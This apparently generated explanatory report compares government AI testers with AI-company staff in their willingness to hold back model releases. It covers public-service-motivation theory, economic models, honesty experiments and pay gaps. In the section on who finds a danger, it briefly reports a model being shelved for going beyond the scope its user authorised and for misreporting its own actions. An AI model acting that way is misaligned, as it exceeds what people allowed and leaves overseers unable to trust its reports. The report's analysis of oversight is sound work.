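# Public-service motivation and AI release decisions: whether government staff resist commercial pressure better than AI company staff

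## Who can hold back an AI release, and why the employer might matter

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what the technology can do. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In most cases the company itself makes the release decision, which is whether to make a new model available outside the company, delay it, or restrict who may use it. A hold is a decision by a company or government to delay, restrict or block a release on safety grounds. Executives can lift a hold because a competitor has released a model, and a minister can overrule the officials who wanted the hold.

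Some people expect government safety staff to resist commercial pressure better than company staff do. A company researcher is paid by the firm that wants to sell the model, and often owns shares in the firm. A government tester has no such stake, and may have accepted lower pay to serve the public. But the tester may have no say in the release, and may answer to politicians who want the model released quickly.

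### How a model reaches the public

Testing starts inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which exists partly to satisfy Californian and European law, describes automated tests that the company runs on each covered model before deployment. OpenAI uses the scores to judge whether the model may have moved into a higher risk tier for threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can follow up a worrying score with slower checks, such as having experts try to break the model's safeguards. The harms in question are more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If too much risk remains after safeguards, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down.

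Outsiders test the model if the company lets them. OpenAI says only that it may seek their input. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Government testers also depend on the companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded by the British government in 2023, tests models but has no power to block them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' latest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. American testing is voluntary too, and the White House finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS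 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Company executives then decide, and waiting costs the company money. Willison (2026) reproduces an argument by the policy writer Dean Ball that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so every week of delay leaves less time to earn it back. Ball was complaining about government limits, but a delay that a company imposes on itself has the same effect.

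A government can intervene before or after a release, and in June 2026 the US government did both. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it generally. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request followed an executive order that called on AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for review.

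On 12 June, after Anthropic had released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The company switched both models off worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) described his proposal as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

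### Finding a danger, recommending a hold, ordering one

In both companies and governments, the person who finds a danger in an AI model, the person who recommends holding the model back and the person with authority to order the hold are usually different people. News reports tend to attribute the decision to "the company" or "the government".

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't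 quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster", in the policy's word. The board can reverse the decision.

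The Astra hold is evidence that leaders listened to researchers, but weaker evidence that the researchers could have stopped a chief executive who was determined to release. Beaumont places the decision within a wider effort by OpenAI to slow down, one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and staff have little to resist when their leaders already want to be cautious.

Anthropic divides the work a little differently. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, then jointly make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument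 that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This exception matters here because "our rivals will do it anyway" is one of the most common forms of commercial pressure.

Government testers mostly find dangers and sometimes make recommendations. The administration issued the June directive under export-control law, which is a different power from a tester's access to a model. On 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced a six-week hold on Anthropic's newest model, he suggested that new legislation could let CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center (renamed CAISSI in 2026), determine when a pause is warranted.

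A fair comparison of government and company staff looks at people who have the same role but different employers. Much of the argument about the two groups goes wrong by comparing people in different roles. For example, if a minister is better able to stop a release than a lab researcher, that shows the effect of authority and reveals very little about the effect of the employer.

### Public service motivation

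By the mid-1800s, academics had remarked that public employees have different motives, according to the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *A spirit of service to the community*. Older British writing also refers to a "public-service ethos". James Perry and Lois Wise, two American scholars of public administration, began the modern research in 1990. In Apolitical's *Public service is overlooked in government*, Perry recalls that his professors used to tell him public servants were different, "without systematic scientific evidence".

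Perry and Wise named public service motivation and defined it as a "predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions" (quoted in QIC-WD's *Public Service Motivation*). In plainer terms, it is a wish to do work that benefits others or society. The definition concerns a person's motives and does not specify an employer. QIC-WD notes that people in private non-profit work can have it too, and nothing rules it out in a safety researcher at an AI company.

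Researchers mostly measure public-service motivation by questionnaire. Perry published the best-known one in 1996, starting from six dimensions. Compassion, self-sacrifice and concern for social justice relate to other people's welfare, while civic duty, attraction to policy-making and commitment to the public interest relate to public life. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as that making a difference to society means more to them than personal achievement. The researcher combines the answers into a score and checks statistically whether answers to related items correlate.

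Such a score has limits as a guide to release decisions. People report their own motives, and most can guess which answers sound admirable. Self-sacrifice looks directly relevant to someone who may lose a job by objecting, but another dimension, attraction to policy-making, seems much less so. Faith in governing institutions, which Perry lists among the typical traits, could weaken resistance to a release if it makes an official readier to defer to a minister. Perry and Wise wanted to explain why people choose public work and how well they do it, which is a different question from whether those people would refuse to sign off on something dangerous. Studies of how public employees behave are better evidence on that than what employees say about themselves.

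### What the employer changes

The people an employer attracts could affect whether an AI release is held back. People with certain motives or abilities choose certain employers, which is called self-selection. If government work draws people who care more about harm to strangers, government testers will start out more willing to object. AI companies can also attract people who are willing to object, since a researcher who worries about AI may reasonably want to work where the models are.

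The employer also affects what a person risks by objecting to a release. A lab employee who objects puts a large salary at risk, and if the objection succeeds, the delay may lower the value of the employee's equity (shares or rights to shares in the company). Anthropic's own policy bars organizations that formally review its risk reports, and the individuals who carry out the reviews, from holding a financial interest in the company. It sets no such condition for the in-house experts who write the reports. A civil servant has no such equity at stake, but has superiors who can end their career.

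Two people with equally valuable jobs can face very different risks of losing them. Job protection means legal limits on dismissing or demoting an employee, including one who objects, and many countries grant it to career civil servants. Companies can also promise protections. Anthropic commits to protecting staff who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, accepting anonymous reports, and not using non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. However, the company describes this policy as voluntary, and its board can amend it.

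### When objecting is worth the cost

A simple condition puts these considerations on one scale. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. A staff member objects when

m·q·D > f·V + q·e·S

where

- m is the weight the person puts on harm to others, relative to a dollar of their own;
- q is the chance that objecting changes the decision;
- D is the harm that a hold would avoid, in dollars;
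- f is the chance of losing the job for objecting;
- V is what the job is worth to the person;
- S is the equity the person holds, and e the share of its value that a delay would destroy.

The left side is the good that the person expects to do, as the person values it. On the right is the expected personal cost. The job is at risk whether or not the objection works, whereas the equity loses value only if a delay actually happens, which is why q appears in the equity term and not in the job term. Dividing both sides by q gives a more convenient form:

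m·D > (f/q)·V + e·S

The right side is now the threshold for objecting, which is how much harm, weighted by how much the person cares, would make objecting worthwhile. People with a lower threshold object more readily. Here are the thresholds for some invented people.

| Person | q | f | V | e·S | m·D must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researcher with $5m of equity, e = 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | $3m | $100,000 | $1.6m |
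| The same researcher without equity | 0.2 | 0.1 | $3m | $0 | $1.5m |
| The same researcher with equity and a protected job | 0.2 | 0.02 | $3m | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Government tester with a protected job | 0.02 | 0.02 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Government tester without protection | 0.02 | 0.2 | $500,000 | $0 | $5m |

The protected government tester's threshold is less than a third of the lab researcher's, which fits the common expectation. Without the protection, f rises from 0.02 to 0.2 and the tester's threshold rises tenfold, to more than three times the researcher's. To object as readily as the researcher, this tester would have to care roughly three times as much about harm to others, which is a lot to expect from public service motivation.

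Removing equity lowers the researcher's threshold by only $100,000, while protecting the job lowers it by $1.2 million. The threshold depends mostly on the ratio f/q, so job protection and authority can outweigh the absence of equity. The tester's position is weak largely because q is low. Someone whose objection has a one-in-fifty chance of mattering needs a very safe job before objecting makes sense.

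The numbers are made up, and other numbers would change the ranking. With the same e, a researcher who held $75 million of shares would stand to lose as much through equity as through the job. The sign of e is also uncertain, because a disastrous release could hurt the share price far more than a delay, in which case equity would favor holding back the release. The condition also leaves out people who object out of duty, with no hope of changing the outcome. An employer that attracted many of them would do better than the table suggests.

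### Four questions for every case

In real cases, the values of q and f are unknown, but the answers to four questions provide much the same information more roughly. The questions apply equally to a drug reviewer, a rocket engineer and an AI tester.

1. Who had authority to stop the decision? The answer separates people who failed to object from people who objected and had no power, and it is the nearest thing to an estimate of q.
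2. Where did the pressure come from? A company's pressure comes mainly from revenue and rivals. An official may face the regulated industry, a minister or the official's own managers, and having no shares in a company is little defense against a minister.
3. What did objecting cost? Dismissal is the plainest cost. Lost promotion, lost equity and a damaged name in a small profession count as well, as does the absence of any cost where the law or a superior protected the objector.
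4. Did the hold survive the pressure to lift it? A hold that ends because someone fixed the problem has done its job, and one that ends because a launch date arrived has failed. Anthropic's hold of November 2026 is too recent to judge. Amodei has said he could extend it if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

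## Whether public employees are differently motivated

Many people expect government safety staff to resist commercial pressure better than company staff, on the assumption that people who choose public service have a higher m, the weight they put on harm to others. Economists have built models of how people who care about a service would act in each kind of organization. They have also compared how such people behave, mostly by counting unpaid overtime and running games in which cheating is easy and profitable. The studies covered nurses, teachers and students, so applying them to AI testers needs some justification.

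### Who benefits from extra effort

Francois (2000), in *'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision*, brought the idea into formal economics. He assumed that some employees care about the service they help to provide, and asked which kind of organization can get more effort from them because of that concern. The answer depends on whether the organization has a residual claimant, someone who keeps the money left after it has paid its costs. A company's owner is a residual claimant, but a government bureau usually has none.

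A nurse at a private hospital may care about her patients but still be tempted to slack. Bad care would cost the owner money, so she can expect the owner to cover any work she neglects, perhaps by calling in other staff. Because her patients will get much the same care either way, her concern for them gives her no reason to work hard, and the owner has to pay her enough that she fears losing the job. A manager at a government hospital keeps no profit and has less reason to cover for her. Her patients would suffer if she slacked there, so her concern for them makes her work, and the hospital can get the same effort for a lower wage.

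In notation simpler than Francois's own, the nurse works hard when

s·J + b·Δ > c

where

- s is the chance that slacking costs her the job;
- J is what the job is worth to her above her next best option;
- b is how much she cares about the service;
- Δ is how much the service suffers if she slacks;
- c is what the effort costs her.

In the private hospital, Δ is close to zero, so J must be large enough on its own. In the government hospital, Δ is positive, so J can be smaller.

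An owner can also profit from employees' extra effort. Francois pointed out in a 2003 working paper, *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, that a for-profit employer can respond to this effort by cutting costs elsewhere, so that the public gets no better service. Employees who foresee this will not make the extra effort. For example, if a safety researcher at an AI company works weekends to finish a test early, the company may release the model earlier. A government tester's extra work adds to nobody's profit, although a minister can still offset it by cutting the agency's budget.

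The argument about slack applies less well to AI. It depends on the owner wanting to maintain the quality of the service. A hospital's owner wants to because patients notice bad care, but an AI company's customers may never notice weak testing for a rare danger. If they don't, the owner has little reason to make up for a researcher's slack, so Δ is no longer zero and the researcher's concern motivates her in the company too. Government's advantage over a company is therefore probably smaller in AI safety than in nursing.

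*Making a Difference*, a later paper by Francois, explains why someone who cares about a service would take a badly paid job providing it. She has a reason to take the job if the employer cannot enforce good work, because whoever got it instead might slack. Otherwise, she can leave it to someone else. Francois gives the example of heading a university department, which most academics would rather leave to a colleague until one who wants the job for selfish reasons looks likely to get it.

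By this reasoning, people worried about AI would accept low pay at a government testing agency to keep someone careless from getting the job. They could also take a job at an AI lab for the same reason, since Francois leaves open whether the employer is a government, a charity or a company.

### Staff who are biased for or against the companies

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2004) showed that an agency can do better with biased staff than with staff who share its preferences, so the bias of people already worried about AI could help a testing agency.

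In his model an official decides whether a client gets something, such as a welfare benefit or an operation. The official can work hard to find out which decision is correct, or can save the effort and make more mistakes. Pay does not depend directly on accuracy, so effort depends partly on how the official feels about the client. Let β₁ be what the client gains from getting the thing, rather than a refusal, when getting it is correct. Let β₀ be what the client gains from a refusal when refusal is correct. If the two situations are equally likely, and hard work raises the chance of a correct decision by Δe, the work is worth ½(β₀ + β₁)·Δe to the client. An official who puts weight v on the client's welfare, and for whom the work costs d, will do it without any threat from above when

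v·½(β₀ + β₁)·Δe > d

A heart patient wants bypass surgery only if he needs it, so both β's are positive and a sympathetic doctor works harder at the diagnosis. A tax evader wants the tax office to get his case wrong, strongly enough to make β₀ + β₁ negative for taxpayers on average. The tax official with a personal reason to be accurate is therefore one who dislikes taxpayers, which means his v is negative.

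Complaints add to this effect. Clients protest against mistakes that hurt them and keep quiet about mistakes in their favor. For example, a driver may want to avoid a fine equally whether or not he was speeding. For him β₀ + β₁ is zero, but he gains on balance from a careless police officer because he can get a wrongful fine overturned. So the police do better with officers who are a little hostile to drivers.

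An AI company that wants clearance for a model resembles this driver. Suppose clearance would bring in the same revenue R whether or not the model is dangerous. Then β₁ is R, β₀ is −R, and the company will contest a mistaken hold but not a mistaken clearance. By Prendergast's logic, testers who are somewhat hostile to AI companies would examine the models more carefully than neutral ones. This argument is weaker if the company expects to pay for any disaster, because it would then want dangerous models caught too.

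The model relies heavily on the assumption that superiors can see what the official has found and that the official can recommend only what the findings support. Bias therefore changes how hard officials look but not what they report. A real tester convinced that AI is dangerous could overstate a weak result, and after a few false alarms ministers might stop listening.

Recruitment is another problem because an agency cannot easily see an applicant's bias. Prendergast found that if potential applicants disagree enough, the agency ends up with the people it most wants and the people it least wants, while those in between stay away. This is probably because people with strong feelings about an agency's clients place the most value on having power over them. An AI testing agency could attract both people who are alarmed by AI and people who think the alarm is harming a useful industry. Whether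 the agency recommended a hold could then depend on which of them tested the model.

### Slackers and zealots

Caring about harm is of limited use to a tester who cannot recognize a dangerous model. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) model when officials will bother to become experts. Officials are either slackers, who care only about pay, or zealots, who care about the policy that results. In the first of two periods, an official decides whether to make the effort to learn the subject. In the second, the official can stay in government or leave for a better-paid job. The legislature decides how much discretion to give, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default.

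Expertise in the model is worth more inside government than outside. A slacker therefore has no reason to acquire it, and leaves for the higher wage. A zealot may learn and stay, if the discretion is worth more than the lost pay. In simplified notation, the zealot learns when

(1 − t·z)·A + t·(B − g) > c

where

- t is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so;
- z is the share of zealots among recruits;
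- A is what it is worth to the zealot to decide with knowledge instead of without it in the first period;
- B is what it is worth to the zealot to decide as an expert in the second period, with more discretion, compared with leaving the decision to an uninformed newcomer with less;
- g is the pay gap between the outside job and the government one;
- c is the cost of learning.

In an invented example, A is 2, B is 7, the pay gap g is 3, c is 3, and z is 0.5. With secure tenure (t = 0.9), the left side is 4.7 and the zealot learns. If t falls to 0.2, the left side is 2.6 and the zealot does not learn. If tenure is secure but the pay gap rises to 5, the left side is 2.9 and the zealot still does not learn. Giving experts less discretion, so that B falls from 7 to 5, also produces 2.9 when tenure is secure and the pay gap stays at 3.

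Only two outcomes are possible. Either nobody learns and everybody leaves after the first period, or zealots become experts and stay. Neither outcome produces what scholars of government call neutral competence, the old ideal of disinterested experts who carry out whatever the legislature wants. A legislature that wants expertise has to let policy move some way towards what the experts prefer.

An expert AI testing agency full of worried people is therefore roughly what Gailmard and Patty would predict. But to keep those people, the agency must offer them secure jobs and a real say over what worries them. UK AISI cannot block a release, so it has limited say to offer. A government that weakens job protection, as the US government recently has, lowers t. The model also predicts that a legislature will give no discretion to officials whose views are too far from its own. The more alarmed the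 testers are, the less authority they can expect from a government that wants models released quickly, so in the condition for objecting, their m is high and their q is low.

A large supply of worried applicants can also backfire, because an expert can leave for better pay and trust that the next recruit will care enough to do the work. If the share of applicants who are worried is close enough to 100%, nobody finds it worthwhile to build expertise.

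The assumption in Gailmard and Patty's model that is weakest for AI is that expertise loses value outside government. The model requires only some of that expertise to lose value, and for a tester this might be knowledge of how a department reaches decisions. Technical expertise is probably worth as much to a lab. People who care only about pay would then have a reason to acquire it too, and both they and people who care about policy would have a reason to leave.

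### Unpaid overtime

These models assume that some people care about a public service, but they leave open whether government has more of them than companies do. Unpaid work is one of the few signs of such concern that researchers can count. In *How important is pro-social behaviour in the delivery of public services?*, Gregg, Grout and colleagues (2011) used British data to compare unpaid overtime in for-profit firms and in the non-profit sector, where they included public employees.

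The main comparison covers education, health and social care, where 46 percent of non-profit workers did some unpaid overtime, against 29 percent of for-profit workers, according to Deed Consulting's *More on pay, incentives and motivation* (2008), a summary of an early version of the research. Controlling for differences in the workers and their jobs reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 12, according to Public Finance's *Public service ethos generates hours of unpaid work* (2008). Among those who did unpaid overtime, public sector workers also did more of it, averaging nine hours 35 minutes against eight hours 20 minutes. The total difference was 120 million hours a year, equal to the work of 60,000 extra people.

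Someone may work overtime for selfish reasons, such as hoping for promotion or because everyone else in the office does. In the 2008 working paper, Gregg and colleagues concluded that such unspoken bargains and social norms could not explain the whole difference.

Gregg and colleagues also followed people who moved between sectors. If working in public service made people more generous, those who joined should have started doing more unpaid overtime, and those who left should have done less. Instead, people who moved did about as much as before. But for-profit workers who already did unpaid overtime were more likely than their colleagues to move to the non-profit sector. Both findings suggest self-selection, meaning that public service attracts people who are already generous rather than making them so.

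This suggests that AI researchers who move from a lab to a government agency, including those on loan, would care about harm roughly as much as they did at the lab. But people who change sector may be unusual, and a study of teachers and care workers could miss an effect that exists among regulators.

A gap in unpaid overtime still appears across the British economy in figures that do not adjust for occupation. Trades Union Congress figures for 2023, published in FE News' *Analysis by TUC reveals UK employees contributed £26 billion in unpaid overtime*, show that 16.7 percent of public sector workers did unpaid overtime, against 11.9 percent in the private sector. Teachers, 40 percent of whom did unpaid overtime, probably account for a good part of the difference.

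### Dice games in India and Denmark

Honesty is more relevant to a tester's job than overtime is, because a tester under pressure can always soften a report. Researchers have measured honesty with games in which each player reports on a series of die rolls and earns more for some reports than for others. No single report can be proved false, but a player who is lucky far too often over dozens of rolls has almost certainly lied.

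For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India, each roll a die 42 times in private and report the numbers. Students earned more for reporting higher numbers. In their 2014 working paper, they reported that about a third of the students claimed totals that an honest player would reach less than one time in a hundred. Students who cheated were 6.3 percent more likely to want a government job. Students who were less generous in a separate test were also more likely to want one.

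To check whether results in the game reflect dishonesty at work, the same researchers gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance an earlier study had recorded through random checks over two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.1 percent more likely to have been fraudulently absent. Overall, the nurses cheated much less than the students, which is a reason not to assume that students who want government jobs resemble the people who hold them.

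*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. The researchers invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to an online survey and received 862 usable responses. Graduates in these fields make up about 60 percent of the Danish state's administrative staff. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported the number they had thought of. A match earned an extra two kroner, about 33 US cents.

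An honest player matches one roll in six. The researchers therefore estimated how often a student cheated from Y, the number of matches the student claimed:

cheat rate = (6/5)·(Y/40 − 1/6)

Honest players would have averaged 6.7 matches, and only 12 percent would have reached ten, but 73 percent of the students claimed ten or more. A student who claimed 15 matches has an estimated cheat rate of 25 percent. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others.

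A simple framework from Hanna and Wang helps to reconcile the two countries. In their account, a person prefers government when

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

where k is the government wage and f(A) is the private wage that someone of ability A could earn. The term g(P, C) is what the person gets from government work beyond the wage. It rises with P, the person's taste for serving the public, and with C, their readiness to profit from corruption. Where officials can easily collect bribes or skip work, C makes government attractive to dishonest people. Where they cannot, P matters more. The Danish data fit this account. Barfort and colleagues found that the dishonest students cared more about pay and leaned towards better-paid private jobs, while students who gave more to charity in another game were both more honest and keener on public service. Allowing for these two motives shrank the link between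 honesty and career choice by 30 percent.

So whether honest people choose government jobs depends on what dishonest people can gain from those jobs. Government AI testers in Britain and the United States have few chances to take bribes, so Denmark is the closer comparison. But a testing job could lead to a well-paid one at a lab, and someone who took it for that reason might go easy on a future employer. The Danish study also compared public administration with fields such as finance, law and lobbying. A lab's safety team may attract different people from those fields, including some who would have ranked public administration first.

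### Caution and job security

In the Indian study, Hanna and Wang found no difference in risk aversion between students who preferred government jobs and those who preferred company jobs. This gives little support to the common view of civil servants as cautious people who want a safe job. Even if that view were accurate, the effect on a hold would be unclear, because a cautious tester fears both being blamed for a disaster and being fired for objecting. Job protection reduces only the second fear, so caution should favor holds where jobs are secure and work against them where they are not.

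Protection may also make people work less. *Trade unions and unpaid overtime in Britain* (2010) compares employees covered by a union agreement with those who are not. In for-profit work outside the caring services, covered employees worked fewer unpaid hours, which the paper attributes partly to union protection and partly to weaker financial incentives. In non-profit caring work, union members worked more unpaid hours than covered colleagues who had not joined, apparently because they cared more about the people they served. Both groups were covered, so this difference is better evidence about motives than about protection. If the first finding holds for testers, a government may have to accept somewhat less effort to have staff who can safely object. That seems worthwhile when the main danger is that a tester will keep quiet.

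### Reporting wrongdoing and refusing a superior

People who score high on surveys of public service motivation may simply be choosing the admirable answers. In *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues checked this by comparing students' scores on a 16-item motivation questionnaire with their cheating in the dice game. The comparison covered the 441 Danish students who put public administration first or thought they would probably work in it. Those who scored above the median cheated 13 percentage points less than the rest. The scores therefore predict behavior that nobody can observe, which is evidence that they reflect more than a wish to look good.

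However, motivation is a weak predictor of any individual's honesty, accounting for only about 6 percent of the variation in cheating. Of the traits the questionnaire measured, self-sacrifice and commitment to the public interest had the strongest links with honesty, and attraction to policy-making had the weakest. An agency that hired people for their interest in AI policy would therefore be selecting for the trait least linked to honesty.

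Evidence on reporting wrongdoing is more limited. Olsen and colleagues summarize American research by Wright, Hassan and Park, who found that managers with higher public service motivation tend to have staff with higher motivation, and that these staff are more willing to report unethical conduct, though it is easy to be willing when there is nothing to report. In an experiment by Christensen and Wright, reminding people of public service values did not make them behave more ethically, so speeches about the agency's mission are unlikely to help much.

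None of these studies tested whether people would refuse an order. A player who tells the truth in the dice game gives up a few dollars but does not defy a superior or risk a career. Unpaid overtime is even less like refusal, because it usually pleases the boss. An official who works late to finish a safety report may be just as willing to shorten it when the minister's office asks.

People who are honest in the game may also be more obedient. Olsen and colleagues cite Swiss studies in which pupils who cheated more also misbehaved more in class, and prisoners who cheated more broke more prison rules. An honest, obedient tester would probably record a dangerous result accurately even if a minister hoped for a safe one. But if the minister then used a legal power to order the release anyway, the same respect for rules could lead the tester to go along with it.

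## What pay and prestige do to recruitment, and the AI pay gap

A government can change who applies for a testing job, most directly through pay. A common argument for low pay is that people who want money will go elsewhere, so anyone who accepts a low wage must care about the work. If so, the gap between government and AI company salaries helps government by raising m, the weight that testers put on harm to others. Economists have tested the argument in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda by advertising the same job differently in different places.

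### When low pay selects for devotion

In Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, a model shows where the argument works and where it fails. People differ in ability, a, and in prosociality, s, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much they care about the people they would serve. If we leave out the cost of applying and the risk of rejection, one version of the model has a person apply when

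ξs² + a·s + M > v·a² + a

where

- M is the material benefit of the public job, including future pay;
- ξ is how much effort improves the service;
- v is how steeply private earnings rise with ability.

The left side is the value of the public job to the person, and the right side is the value of their best private alternative. Ability raises the right side faster, because private earnings depend more on performance. Here is an invented example in which ξ and v are both 1.

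| Ability | Who applies when M = 1 | Who applies when M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | people with s above 0.37 | everyone |
| 1.5 | nobody | people with s above 0.77 |

Among people of ability 0.8, higher pay brings in applicants who care little about the service, which is the concern behind the argument. But nobody of ability 1.5 applies at the lower wage, and only devoted people of that ability apply at the higher one. An employer that can recognize ability and hires the most able applicants therefore gets better staff without losing devotion. This holds only while the public job pays able people less than they could earn elsewhere. If M rose above 3.75, everyone of ability 1.5 would apply.

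### Three recruitment drives

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas, and it advertised through colleges in 106 places. Researchers randomly assigned 65 of the places to offer 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 to offer 3,750, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Applicants took a three-hour exam that included an IQ test and a questionnaire on public service motivation.

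*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) reported no sign that higher pay attracted less motivated people. Applicants at the better-paying sites scored slightly higher on motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate for job offers from 43 to 58 percent.

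Applicants answered the questionnaire while trying to get the job, though, and higher pay gives them more reason to look good. Attraction to policy-making, one of the traits that rose with pay, had the weakest link with honesty in the Danish dice game. The researchers also did not study how well the new agents did their work.

The Zambian experiment did follow people into the job. In 2010 the health ministry was creating the post of community health assistant for remote villages. Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group advertised the chance to serve the community, and posters in the other advertised a career that could lead to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied rather than what the job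 offered them.

The career posters drew applicants with better exam results. Their average prosociality was lower than the other group's (2.34 against 2.51), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The measure was also crude, combining whether applicants expected to stay in the community with a picture test of how closely they identified with it. Local panels then interviewed almost five people for each post and chose mostly on ability. The people they chose averaged 2.55 for prosociality in both groups.

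Over 18 months, the assistants recruited with career posters each made an average of 94 more household visits than the others, who averaged 319, a difference of 29 percent. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight was 25 percent lower. Both groups reported working similar hours, so the career group seems to have used its time better. Exam scores and the other measured traits explain only 44 percent of the gap in visits. An employer could not have got the same staff simply by choosing the service-poster applicants with the best exam results.

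In Uganda, however, the promise of money did harm. The charity BRAC was recruiting part-time health promoters, who visit households, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings varied widely. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* describes how researchers showed each of 4,863 women one of three leaflets, then invited her to apply. One leaflet said promoters could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another said up to 30,000, and the third said at least 7,000.

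The 200,000-shilling leaflet drew about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the 7,000-shilling one. But women who had volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who hadn't were more likely to. Recruits from the high-pay leaflet did fewer checks before and after births, and were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. BRAC has since put less emphasis on the money and more on volunteering.

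### Why money put people off in Uganda

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, attributes the Ugandan result to what the leaflets led women to believe about the job. In a separate test with 6,845 women, 40 percent of the comparison group thought the job put earning money before social goals, and the high-pay leaflet raised that share by 7 percentage points. A promoter both sells goods and gives health advice, so a woman who knew little else about the job could reasonably take high advertised pay to mean that it was mainly selling.

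The Mexican and Zambian jobs were plainly government service, so applicants had less to infer from the pay. The pay difference in Mexico was also modest, whereas in Uganda the highest pay figure was more than 28 times the lowest. Judging from J-PAL's figures, applicants at the lower-paying Mexican sites had earned about 3,700 pesos in their last jobs and those at the higher-paying sites about 4,500, so both groups were applying for work that paid roughly what they were used to.

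Screening also matters. In Zambia, a panel could compare several candidates and their exam scores. In Uganda, a BRAC officer arrived unannounced, interviewed whoever was interested and appointed one of them, so a weaker group of applicants was more likely to produce a weaker recruit. Screening cannot explain the Mexican result, because that result is about who applied.

Some recruits in Uganda may have quit because they were disappointed by the pay. Few promoters could expect to earn close to 200,000 shillings, and Ashraf and colleagues link the extra departures to recruits who found they would earn less than they had hoped. A government that pays the salary it advertises avoids this problem.

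An AI testing agency is more like the Mexican and Zambian employers than like BRAC, because its applicants are specialists who know what the agency does and it can test their technical skill. Higher salaries would probably attract more capable people without making those hired less devoted, as long as the labs still paid more. The effect could also be small. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a later field study of disease surveillance, found little change from its recruitment measures and more from financial incentives and community monitoring. Staff in the three experiments also did work such as household visits, which did not require them to resist a superior.

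### How much less government pays

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 to attack the safeguards of AI models. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, so the institute already pays far more than its base scale. It also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at the top salary.

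A research job at Anthropic advertised online in January 2026 paid £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity. The bottom of that range is 50 percent more than UK AISI's highest salary and pension contribution combined.

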